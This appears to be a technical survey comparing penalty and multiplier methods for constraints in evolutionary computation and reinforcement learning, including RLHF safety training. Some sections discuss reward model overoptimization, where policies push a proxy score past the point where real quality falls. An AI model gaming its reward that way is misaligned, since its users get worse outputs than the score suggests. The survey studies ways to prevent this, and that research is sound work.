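They started from evolutionary reinforcement learning, which Khadka and Tumer introduced in 2018. It maintains a population of policies that act in the environment and record their varied experience in a shared store. A separate policy, the learner, uses this experience efficiently by training on it with gradients. At regular intervals, a copy of the learner replaces the worst member of the population.

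An obvious way to add a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the learner's reward. Hu and colleagues tried eight fixed penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100, and none suited every task. Weights of 0.1 or less usually led to higher rewards and larger violations, while weights of 1 or more usually led to lower rewards and smaller violations. With the large weights, the violation on several tasks fell at first and then rose again. On the simulated HalfCheetah, both the violation and the reward rose between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps.

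Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to a conflict between the two halves of the algorithm. The learner was trained to satisfy the constraint, but evolution selected policies by reward alone. Policies that broke the constraint filled the shared record with their experience, which the learner then trained on.

Their algorithm, evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning, applies the constraint to both halves. It gives each policy in the population its own multiplier, and one generation runs as follows:

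1. Each policy acts in the environment. The program stores every step together with the policy's multiplier, and keeps a separate record of recent costs.
2. Stochastic ranking sorts the policies by total reward and by the square of the amount by which their cost exceeds the limit.
3. Crossover and mutation alter all but the top-ranked policies.
4. The learner trains on stored steps with the reward R − λC, where λ is the multiplier stored with that step.
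5. Dual ascent updates the learner's multiplier.
6. A copy of the learner replaces the lowest-ranked policy, and the average violation in a sample of recent costs updates the multiplier that belongs to that place.

The learner still needs multipliers because a ranking has no gradient. Deb noted in 1998 that comparison rules need a population and do not work for classical methods that improve one point at a time.

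Hu and colleagues tested their algorithm on five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer. Each robot had to move as well as possible while keeping the average torque per motor at or below 0.4. They compared their algorithm with unconstrained evolutionary reinforcement learning and with two variants of that method, one using dual ascent and the other a fixed weight of 0.001, the best fixed weight they had found. They also compared it with two methods that don't use a population, one based on dual ascent and the other on an interior penalty.

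On Hopper and Swimmer, only the new algorithm met the limit. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, no method did, but the new algorithm violated the limit least. The Ant results show little about constraint handling, because even the unconstrained method stayed within the limit.

In an ablation, the algorithm still did better than the unconstrained method with either stochastic ranking or the multipliers removed, but neither version did well on any task except Ant. This supports the explanation that the two halves of the algorithm have to treat the constraint consistently.

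It is less clear that the multipliers were learned. The published step size is 0.00001, and the average torque can exceed its limit by at most about 0.6, since each control ranges from −1 to 1. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so one million training steps allow at most 1,000 generations. If the program followed these settings, the learner's multiplier could rise from 0.001 to no more than 0.007. The population's multipliers started at random values between 0 and 1 and would also have barely changed. In that case, the learner was training on a random mixture of nearly fixed weights, and the mixture may have helped more than the updates. Hu and colleagues also do not list the value of P, although the earlier results on g10 show how much it can matter.

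### A target for each reward model

Developers usually train a language model as a single policy, so they have no population to sort. They can still avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit and having the training algorithm adjust a multiplier until the policy meets the limit.

Gao and colleagues found that quality rises with a reward model's score only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point. They use it as a limit, training the language model to reach that score but not exceed it.

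The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to supply the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other came from a classifier and measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of several other measures of quality and variety.

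In the two most successful versions of their method, the reward and the KL divergence trade places. The objective is to stay as close as possible to the original model, and the constraints require each reward to reach its proxy point. With a single average reward R and a target θ, the Lagrangian is

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ (R − θ),

where μ is the multiplier. Dividing by μ gives the usual objective with a KL coefficient β of 1/μ, plus a constant. The method therefore still has a KL coefficient, but it finds the value by raising μ until the reward reaches its target. In the earlier example with a common and a rare response, a target of 0.6 for the average reward would lead to μ = 5, or β = 0.2.

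One version requires the reward to reach at least the proxy point, and the other requires the reward to equal it. In the equality version, the multiplier can turn negative and push the reward back down when it is too high. Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, and the equality version did slightly better by the end. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to find the proxy points and another ten to choose the fixed weights. When they trained three times as long, the equality version was more stable than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run.

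Another version kept the usual objective and used the proxy points as upper limits. It stayed within those limits but performed worse, probably because training was unstable.

### A limit on a learned harm score

Limits can also separate two goals that a single reward would mix. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They asked crowdworkers to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark whether each response was harmful in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed with each other more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

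The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The safety labels and comparisons train a cost model, whose score should be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. Zero is therefore the threshold between harmful and harmless, which an ordinary reward score doesn't have. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less.

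Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

Here d is a setting that controls how strict the limit is. Training then uses dual ascent on the multiplier.

The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, through three rounds of data collection and training. The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause of these gains, since each round also included new labels and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses.

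A more direct test used GPT-4 to compare responses from the first round with those from seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than the learned multiplier.

This result is a little surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should in theory have the same optimum. A finer set of weights might have narrowed the gap. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that changing the weight also helps training, since holding even the correct multiplier fixed from the start does not always lead to the correct policy. The one-variable problem is an extreme case, in which every x scores the same at the correct multiplier.

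An average limit has the same weakness here as in robotics. Suppose every harmful response has a cost of 1 and every harmless one a cost of −1. With d = 0.8, at most 10% of responses can be harmful. If the cost model instead gives harmless responses −4, the same limit allows up to 64% of responses to be harmful, because each harmless response offsets four harmful ones. Therefore, d controls the frequency of harm only if the scale of the scores stays the same.

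### Stronger guarantees

Later work has tried to simplify Safe RLHF or strengthen its guarantee. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than standard training, because it needs two learned models and must adjust the policy and the multiplier at the same time. The paper's method trains for reward and safety one after the other.

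Pandit and colleagues objected to guarantees that hold only on average over successive policies. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this objection by proving convergence for the last policy. Its method uses "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from recent gradients to counteract the oscillation of ordinary dual ascent. The user must still set a minimum level of performance for each constrained goal.

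A model may also seem to meet its limit only because of a lucky sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. Its method adds a test on held-out data and accepts the model only if the cost is below the limit with high confidence. For example, if 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% upper bound on the true average is about −0.4. The model would pass with a limit of 0 and fail with a limit of −0.45. The guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

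Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the multiplier without training the language model. For a given λ and β, the earlier formula gives the best policy, with R − λC as the reward. The average cost of this policy never rises as λ increases. A program can therefore sample responses from the frozen model once, reweight them to estimate the average cost for any λ, and use binary search to find the λ that meets the limit. It then generates several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

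Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the frozen model produces them equally often. Limiting the average cost to −0.8 means that at most 10% of responses can be harmful. The multiplier that achieves this is 1.05 if β is 0.5, and 0.61 if β is 0.1. A user who sets the weight by hand has to find a new value whenever β changes, but the limit can stay the same.

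For a model with 3 billion parameters, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. Smaller values violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. According to learned reward and cost models, this method balanced helpfulness and safety best among those that leave the language model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, barely changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned evaluators. That is plausible, but the learned evaluators also came from the Safe RLHF project, whose data resembles the data used to train the cost model that selected the responses. The improvements they detected may appear mainly in the scores of models trained on such data.

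Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the calculated multiplier, but it is too loose to be useful at ordinary settings. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β equal to 1 and λ at most 2, reducing one term of the bound to 0.1 would take more than 600 billion sampled responses per prompt. The actual error is probably far smaller, as the experiments suggest.

Their paper describes two other successors to Safe RLHF. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on preference data. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average, to keep harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones.

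### Where the limit comes from

People can discuss a limit on torque or on time spent in a dangerous area without knowing how the training algorithm works. A safety regulation or a motor's specifications may supply the limit. The limit also stays the same if an engineer rescales the reward.

Learned scores lack this advantage because a reward model's units are arbitrary. A target of 3.4 can't be interpreted without seeing responses with that score. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the choice more interpretable by setting the minimum helpfulness score relative to two known policies. The new policy has to close 70% of the gap between the reference policy's score and the score of a policy that always picks the most helpful response. If those scores were 2 and 4, the minimum would be 3.4. The requirement no longer depends on the reward model's units, but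 someone still has to choose the percentage.

The proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues have a clearer justification, since they mark where quality peaks, but finding them takes the same kind of trial runs as tuning a weight. The two rewards also had to be studied together, because targets from runs with one reward at a time worked less well than targets from a surface fitted to both.

Errors in the targets hurt performance. When Moskovitz and colleagues set the targets 10% too low, performance improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. When they set them 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the useful point and performance fell. A 10% error is large for the intent score, because a tenth of the score is most of the range it covered (about 0.44 to 0.50) in the runs that located the proxy points.

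Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training needed for the search by adjusting the targets during a single run. The program trains the model to reach one set of targets, measures quality, and chooses the next set with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and the final one. Performance was strong, although some searches stopped at a local optimum. The researchers caution that the range of reasonable targets was small, so the starting set may already have contained a good one. The search also has to measure true quality repeatedly, which in practice would usually require human ratings.

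Even a well-chosen target may limit the wrong quantity. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that neither KL penalties nor reward targets account for where the reward model is reliable. A response far from the reference policy can still resemble the reward model's training data, and one that scores below the target can be unlike anything in that data. In their experiments, the reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses used only tokens that the training data made plausible, and on 58.1% when they did not.

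Their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that would not occur in that data and leaves the value of other tokens unchanged. It needs neither a KL coefficient nor a target score. But a language model gives nearly every token some probability, so in practice someone has to choose a cutoff below which a token counts as implausible.

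## Which lessons were passed on and which were found again

Runarsson and Yao remarked that choosing a penalty weight is a hard problem in itself. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues made a similar point about reinforcement learning, writing that finding the right multiplier "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", a line that Spoor and colleagues quote. Anyone who has tuned such a weight could make this complaint, so Paternain and colleagues may not have taken it from Runarsson and Yao.

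### Telling influence from coincidence

The main signs that an idea passed from one field to another are an author who worked in both, a citation, and a statement in the later paper that the earlier work was its starting point. If a similar finding appears later without any of these signs, the later researchers probably found it again or took it from a third field that both fields had drawn on.

Citations alone cannot show whether a lesson was passed on or found again. Researchers may know of work they don't cite, because they pick up ideas from courses, colleagues and reviewers, and conference papers have little room for references. They may also cite work that didn't influence them. Runarsson and Yao, for example, cite Petrowski and Hamida, whose algorithm also found the optimum of problem g04 consistently, but only to note that this work had appeared after they submitted their own.

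Independent discovery also happens among people working on the same problem. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues proved a bound on how much a policy's return can change in one update. They thank Peter Chen, who independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

The test correctly finds a link between that paper and the later one on PID control by Stooke and colleagues, where the link is not in doubt. Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both papers. Stooke and colleagues cite the earlier method and give its time-consuming search for a safe step size as a reason to want something simpler. They tested their controller on the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark, which Achiam also co-wrote.

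### What the constrained reinforcement learning papers cite

Achiam and colleagues' method calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the previous one. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced a version of dual ascent that subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step. These two papers and the one on PID control list about 100 references in total, none of which is about constraint handling in evolutionary algorithms.

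All three cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes for the definition of the problem. For the method of solving it, they draw on different sources:

| Paper | Main sources for the method |
|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Trust-region methods, which limit the size of each policy update; Boyd's lecture notes on subgradient methods |
| Tessler and colleagues | Bertsekas's textbook on nonlinear programming; Borkar's work on updating a policy and a multiplier at different speeds |
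| Stooke and colleagues | Bertsekas, Hestenes and Powell on multiplier methods; Platt and Barr on constrained neural networks; control engineering |

(This is M. J. D. Powell, who wrote on numerical optimization, and not the Powell who worked with Skolnick on genetic algorithms.)

Two of the lists include work close to evolutionary computation. Stooke and colleagues cite a paper on population-based training for video games, but only as an example of what reinforcement learning has achieved. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Mania, Guy and Recht, on training policies by random search, as further evidence that a coefficient can work in one domain and fail badly in another. Researchers in evolutionary computation had learned the same lesson about penalty weights, but here it came from within reinforcement learning.

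Support for the lesson came mainly from the researchers' own experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the robot maximized its reward but spent a great deal of time outside the safe zone. With a weight of 5, it rarely left the zone but never learned to earn any reward.

Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25% and tried the same fixed penalty weights on all of them. At a weight of 0.1, the Swimmer used 32.8%, which was over the limit. The HalfCheetah used 13.9% but made no progress, with a reward of −0.4 compared with 2,990 without a penalty.

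Papers on constrained reinforcement learning also explain why a fixed penalty weight can fail during a single run. An agent's return is low at first and grows as it learns, so a weight that is reasonable later can make the penalty outweigh the reward at the start. The agent then learns only to satisfy the constraint and settles into a poor policy. In evolutionary algorithms, the useful range of weights changes because breeding replaces the population. The two explanations lead to the same advice but describe different processes, as one would expect if the researchers had worked separately.

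Differences in vocabulary may partly explain the missing citations. Evolutionary computation calls the subject "constraint handling" and the method a "penalty function". Tessler and colleagues call a fixed weight "reward shaping", a term with its own literature in reinforcement learning. A search for one set of terms would miss much of the work that uses the other.

The separation is mutual. For *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) found papers through four database queries, each requiring the word "evolutionary" or "swarm". That was reasonable for a review of population-based methods, but it would have excluded nearly all work on constrained reinforcement learning.

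As late as 2026, Spoor and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how λ behaves in Lagrangian methods. They are probably right about Lagrangian methods, but if other penalty weights count, Deb had done something comparable in the welded-beam experiment about 25 years earlier.

### The one clear line of descent

Stochastic ranking meets every part of the test for a lesson that was passed on. Hu and colleagues cite the original paper and say they adopted the method because of the conflict between evolution and the learner. Xin Yao co-wrote both papers.

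The paper mentions three earlier successes of stochastic ranking, in constrained optimization, vehicle routing and problems with many objectives. Yao co-wrote all three papers cited for these. He and his collaborators also brought the method into reinforcement learning, though it may have spread more widely than this list suggests.

Hu and colleagues also borrowed from constrained reinforcement learning. From Tessler and colleagues they took the learner's multiplier update, the idea of limiting average torque, and several of the fixed weights they tested. They end by saying that their work could be a starting point for reconsidering traditional evolutionary techniques in constrained reinforcement learning, which suggests that the field did not yet commonly borrow such techniques.

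### Two branches of mathematical programming

The two fields rarely cite each other, but they have a common origin. Chehouri and colleagues trace penalty functions to Courant, Carroll, and Fiacco and McCormick. Runarsson and Yao cite Fiacco and McCormick's 1968 book for both the general method and the squared penalty. Most of their 13 test problems come from collections that mathematical programmers assembled. One of these programmers, Colville, had found a near-optimal solution to the test problem g04 decades before Runarsson and Yao's method did.

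Researchers in evolutionary computation mostly adopted the penalty methods from this work, in which the user picks a weight and raises it. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly adopted the multiplier methods, in which the algorithm estimates the weight from observed violations. Stooke and colleagues cite the 1969 papers on multiplier methods by Hestenes and M. J. D. Powell. They also build on Platt and Barr, who applied multipliers to neural networks in 1988, a year before the first guidelines on penalties in genetic algorithms.

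This split explains much of why the two fields faced different problems. Researchers in evolutionary computation inherited a method with no feedback rule, so they had to invent rules such as Bean and Hadj-Alouane's. Reinforcement learning researchers had a feedback rule from the start but struggled with oscillation and delay.

Atamna, Auger and Hansen later used multiplier methods in evolutionary computation as well, combining the augmented Lagrangian method with evolution strategies, the family of algorithms that Runarsson and Yao had used.

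With a multiplier, an evolution strategy can rank candidates correctly without the huge penalty weights that make a population settle too early. An example is the problem of minimizing x subject to x ≥ 1. With a quadratic penalty and a weight of 5, a candidate at 0.9 has a score of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so it outranks the true optimum, which has a score of 1. The optimum would need a weight above 10 to outrank this candidate, and a weight above 100 to outrank one at 0.99. Adding a multiplier term with λ = 1 raises the score of the candidate at 0.9 to 1.05, so the optimum ranks first even though the quadratic weight is still 5.

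The multiplier update requires only the measured violation, not a gradient, and an evolutionary algorithm has to compute the violation anyway. The method is not specific to reinforcement learning, and its name suggests that it came from mathematical programming.

Evolutionary computation has also borrowed directly from reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues describe a 2022 evolutionary algorithm for constrained problems by Z. Hu and W. Gong. It uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to choose which genetic operator to apply, not to set penalties.

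Both fields have also drawn on multiobjective optimization, the search for the best available trade-offs between competing goals. Runarsson and Yao considered treating the constraints as an additional objective but doubted that this would make the problem easier. Tessler and colleagues use multiobjective optimization to explain why each set of penalty weights has a different best policy. The two papers cite separate literatures on it, so this is another case of a common source.

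### The ancestry of the KL penalty

The KL penalty has a different origin, because it did not begin as a way to enforce constraints on behavior. One line leads back to the question of how far a policy can safely move in a single update. The bound that Achiam and colleagues proved, which extends work by Kakade and Langford from 2002, gives a typical answer. Up to a constant factor, the improvement from an old policy to a new one is at least

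average advantage − (2γε / (1 − γ)) × average distance.

The advantage is how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's, judged by the results of following the old policy afterwards. ε is the largest absolute value of this advantage in any state, γ is the discount factor, and the distance is the share of action probability that has shifted between the two policies. The researchers then replace this distance with one based on the KL divergence.

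The mathematics thus gives both a penalty on distance and its weight. But with γ = 0.99, the weight is 198ε. The average advantage cannot exceed ε, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the policy shifts less than 1/198 of its action probability, or about 0.5%. Achiam and colleagues note that such steep penalties would make the steps too small, so they replaced the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence, following the trust-region method that John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2015.

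This is a case of over-penalization, and the researchers solved it by replacing the penalty weight with a limit. They reached this solution from a proof about policy updates, without reference to the evolutionary literature on either the problem or the solution.

Schulman was also first author of the 2017 PPO paper, which includes a rule for doubling or halving a KL penalty, so the penalty most likely came from his earlier trust-region work. The rule resembles Bean and Hadj-Alouane's but was probably discovered independently, because few feedback rules are simpler.

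The KL penalty, which penalizes distance from a frozen reference model, has another documented source in work on optimal control from the 2000s. Authorship and later accounts can show where an idea came from, but they are weak evidence that it had no other source. The case that evolutionary computation had no influence on the KL penalty is therefore weaker than the same case for constrained reinforcement learning.

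### Old lessons in new forms

Some lessons reappeared in forms that are easy to overlook, such as the advice from Richardson and colleagues to grade penalties by distance from feasibility. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, unsafe states had a cost of 1 and safe states a cost of 0, so a safe state close to danger had the same cost as one far from it. They added a second cost equal to the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time, which generally helped the agent stay within the original limit.

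Their main reason was to build in a margin of safety, and they mention the smoother cost only as an additional benefit. The two methods also differ in that the evolutionary penalty separates bad violations from mild ones, while the added cost separates safe states close to danger from other safe states.

Evolution strategies and constrained reinforcement learning have also both put feasibility before the objective. In the traditional approach that Runarsson and Yao describe, an evolution strategy without a feasible starting population first minimizes only the constraint violation. Once it has feasible candidates, it minimizes the objective and rejects any infeasible offspring. The method of Achiam and colleagues similarly ignores the reward and reduces the constraint cost when a policy exceeds its limit by so much that no permitted update can bring it back. They justify this step by the geometry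 of the trust region and cite no evolutionary work for it.

The lesson that spread least is that infeasible candidates are worth keeping. Rahimi and colleagues repeat it in their review, arguing that a population needs some infeasible members to converge on a solution at the boundary. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, want every policy to meet the limit throughout training, and they judge a method partly by its total violations. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues is again the exception, because a policy that exceeds its limit can still rank high by chance.

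Some of these verdicts are less certain than they look in the table. Classical textbooks on mathematical programming also warn that a penalty weight can be too small or too large, so the first two lessons could have come partly from that field. "Found again" is still the better description because the reinforcement learning researchers supported both lessons with their own experiments.

| Lesson from evolutionary computation | What happened to it | Evidence |
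|---|---|---|
| No penalty weight suits every problem | Found again | Tessler and colleagues tested the same weights on six robots and cite similar results only from reinforcement learning |
| Weights can fail by being too small or too large | Found again | Achiam and colleagues saw both failures on one task, at weights of 1 and 5 |
| Feedback is better than a preset schedule | Inherited from mathematical programming; for the KL penalty, probably found again | Tessler and colleagues cite Bertsekas and Borkar; Stooke and colleagues cite Platt and Barr; PPO's rule resembles an evolutionary one, but no link is known |
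| Penalties should reflect distance from feasibility | Found again in part | Achiam and colleagues added a graded cost as a safety margin |
| Ranking can replace adding a penalty | Passed on | Yao co-wrote both papers on stochastic ranking, and Hu and colleagues cite the first |
| Infeasible candidates are worth keeping | Mostly not taken up | Stooke and colleagues try to prevent violations throughout training; Hu and colleagues are an exception |

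## Where learned policies differ from evolved solutions

Most advice about penalties in evolutionary computation assumes that the search returns one fixed design, such as a welded beam. A policy assigns probabilities to actions and produces its own training data as it changes, so some of the advice needs correcting before it applies to policies.

### A policy can mix two behaviors

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies under a cost limit of 25. Policy A has a return of 10 but breaks the limit with a cost of 40. Policy B has a return of 4 and a cost of 10. If the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them, its average return is 7 and its average cost is exactly 25. This is the best mixture within the limit, because using A more often would exceed the limit and using it less often would lower the average return.

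No fixed multiplier makes this mixture the only best policy. The penalized scores are 10 − 40λ for A and 4 − 10λ for B, which are equal at λ = 0.2. With a smaller λ the agent always follows A, and with a larger one it always follows B. At exactly 0.2, every mixture scores the same as A or B alone. The cost of the best policy therefore jumps from 40 to 10 as λ passes 0.2, however finely an engineer varies it.

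This weakens the assumption that a suitable weight exists and only has to be found. The problem comes from penalizing every unit of cost, including those the limit permits. An evolutionary-style penalty, which penalizes only the excess over 25, avoids this problem if it applies to the average cost. Beyond an even mixture, each extra percentage point of A adds 0.06 to the return and 0.3 to the cost, so any weight above 0.2 makes the even mixture the single best policy. The penalty used by Pandit and colleagues has this form, though its weight jumps at the limit.

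A KL penalty also selects a single mixture when A and B tie. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the optimal odds of A over B are exp((6 − 30λ)/β), so each λ gives a different mixture. With β = 1, lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.19 raises the share of A from 50% to 57%. With β = 0.01, the same change makes the policy choose A almost always. Language-model training with a very small β can therefore be nearly as sensitive to λ as training without a KL penalty.

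### Why mixing closes the duality gap

For a given λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian J_R − λ(J_C − 25) is the larger of 10 − 15λ and 4 + 15λ. This maximum is lowest at λ = 0.2, where it equals 7. If A and B were beams, the engineer could build only one, so the best feasible value would be 4 and the duality gap would be 3. For policies the gap is zero, because the even mixture of A and B achieves 7.

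In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that constrained Markov decision processes have zero duality gap if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

The proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares, so blending two occupation measures blends their returns and costs in the same proportion. Every blend is the occupation measure of a single policy, so the agent doesn't need the coin toss. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. In the example, limits of 10 and 40 allow returns of 4 and 10, so a limit of 25 must allow at least 7. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply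 a zero gap.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. The gap is small if the network is flexible enough, although training still has to find the right parameters.

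The gap can reappear if the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example. A single policy that matches a blend of policies under one set of transition probabilities may not match it under another.

### From the right multiplier to the right policy

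Even when the duality gap is zero, knowing the correct multiplier may not be enough to find the correct policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that patrols two regions. From a central state it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the center. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible in the center.

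The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two moves with equal probability, since it then spends a third of its time in each place. It cannot learn this policy from a fixed reward. Suppose a step in the center earns 1 and a step in each region earns that region's weight, λ₁ or λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the center, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies tie, much as every x did in the one-variable problem.

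Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires randomization. If the constrained optimum randomizes, it must therefore tie with a deterministic policy at the correct multiplier.

State augmentation gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the policy learns the best response to each of many sampled multiplier values. Once the agent is in use, dual ascent keeps updating the multipliers. A neglected region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there, so the multipliers record how far behind the agent is on visiting each region.

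A proof shows that the agent's long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and that its return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In one test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met these requirements.

Ordinary dual ascent can also meet the requirements on average if training never stops, but it reacts more slowly. In the small example, its policy had to relearn its response, so it changed about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed 1, while the augmented policy changed immediately.

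State augmentation requires the agent to measure its costs during use. It suits tasks that call for alternating behavior, such as patrolling several regions. It is less suited to a limit on average collisions, because a robot may meet that limit by alternating between reckless and careful periods, which its engineers never intended.

### Making the last policy converge

Most developers want to stop training and release the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that, under a standard method, the policy can oscillate as training continues, even on a problem with only two actions. Releasing a mixture of all the policies from training would mean picking one at random for each use.

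*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains the oscillation with a simplified problem that has two variables, where one is adjusted to increase their product and the other to decrease it. Each ordinary gradient step moves the pair around the solution and slightly away from it. If the step size times the strength of the interaction is 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

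An optimistic update follows twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. With the same step size, the distance then shrinks by about 0.5% per step. For language models, the paper proves that the last policy converges to the optimum if the method can set the probability of every response freely. For a neural network, it proves only that the policy converges to a neighborhood of the optimum. The neighborhood's size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Both the policy and the multiplier need optimistic updates.

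### Penalties that keep growing

Runarsson and Yao found an upper bound on useful penalty weights, but policy gradients have no equivalent bound because they keep growing with λ. Suppose the return gradient pushes a parameter up by 1 and the penalty pushes it down by λ. The net push is −8 at λ = 9 and −98 at λ = 99. With a fixed learning rate, the step at λ = 99 is about 12 times as long and could ruin a policy that the smaller step would have improved. If the program learns λ during training, no learning rate chosen in advance suits every value.

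Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ solves this problem, and SafePO and Spoor and colleagues both weight reward and cost this way. The net pushes become −0.8 and −0.98. The best policy for each λ stays the same, because dividing a function by a positive constant doesn't change where its maximum is.

The division caps the size of the update, but it also weakens the return gradient. At λ = 99, that gradient has only 1% of its original weight, even if the current policy incurs no cost, so the agent learns its task very slowly until λ falls. Optimizers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, offset part of this slowdown. A ranking does not have this problem because it compares feasible candidates on the objective alone, however large r is.

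GRPO limits the penalty in another way if the program subtracts the weighted cost before it standardizes the scores in a group. Suppose a group has two harmless responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and two harmful ones with the same rewards and a cost of 1. With λ = 100, the standardized scores are 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The difference between a good and a bad harmless response has almost disappeared, as in an over-penalized ranking. If all four responses were harmless, the scores would depend only on the rewards.

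Penalty weights above the useful range therefore harm a policy to different degrees, depending on how the program scales its updates.

### Infeasible candidates as bridges

Runarsson and Yao describe infeasible candidates as bridges between separate feasible regions. On problem g12, the feasible spheres have a radius of 0.25 and their centers are 1 apart, so a candidate must cross at least 0.5 of infeasible space to reach the next sphere. A population can keep some members in this gap while others stay feasible. Most policy training keeps only one policy, which cannot be in the gap and feasible at the same time.

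However, learned policies have less need to cross infeasible regions. Under a limit on average cost, any blend of two feasible policies is also feasible, because its cost lies between theirs. Feasible policies therefore never form separate regions, by the argument about occupation measures. For example, a robot might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Every path halfway between the two hits the obstacle, but a policy can gradually shift probability from left to right without ever taking the middle path.

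Training may still be unable to use this route, because it adjusts a network's parameters, not its occupation measure. Many robot policies draw each action from a bell curve around an average. Moving that average from left to right passes through averages that send the robot straight into the obstacle. A population might help, so the advice to keep infeasible candidates still has some practical value here, even though it loses its theoretical basis.

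### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have recently brought populations to language-model training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters by repeating these steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Have each copy respond to the training prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and compute its reward.
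3. Standardize the 30 rewards.
4. Move the original model along the average of the 30 noise patterns, weighted by their standardized rewards.

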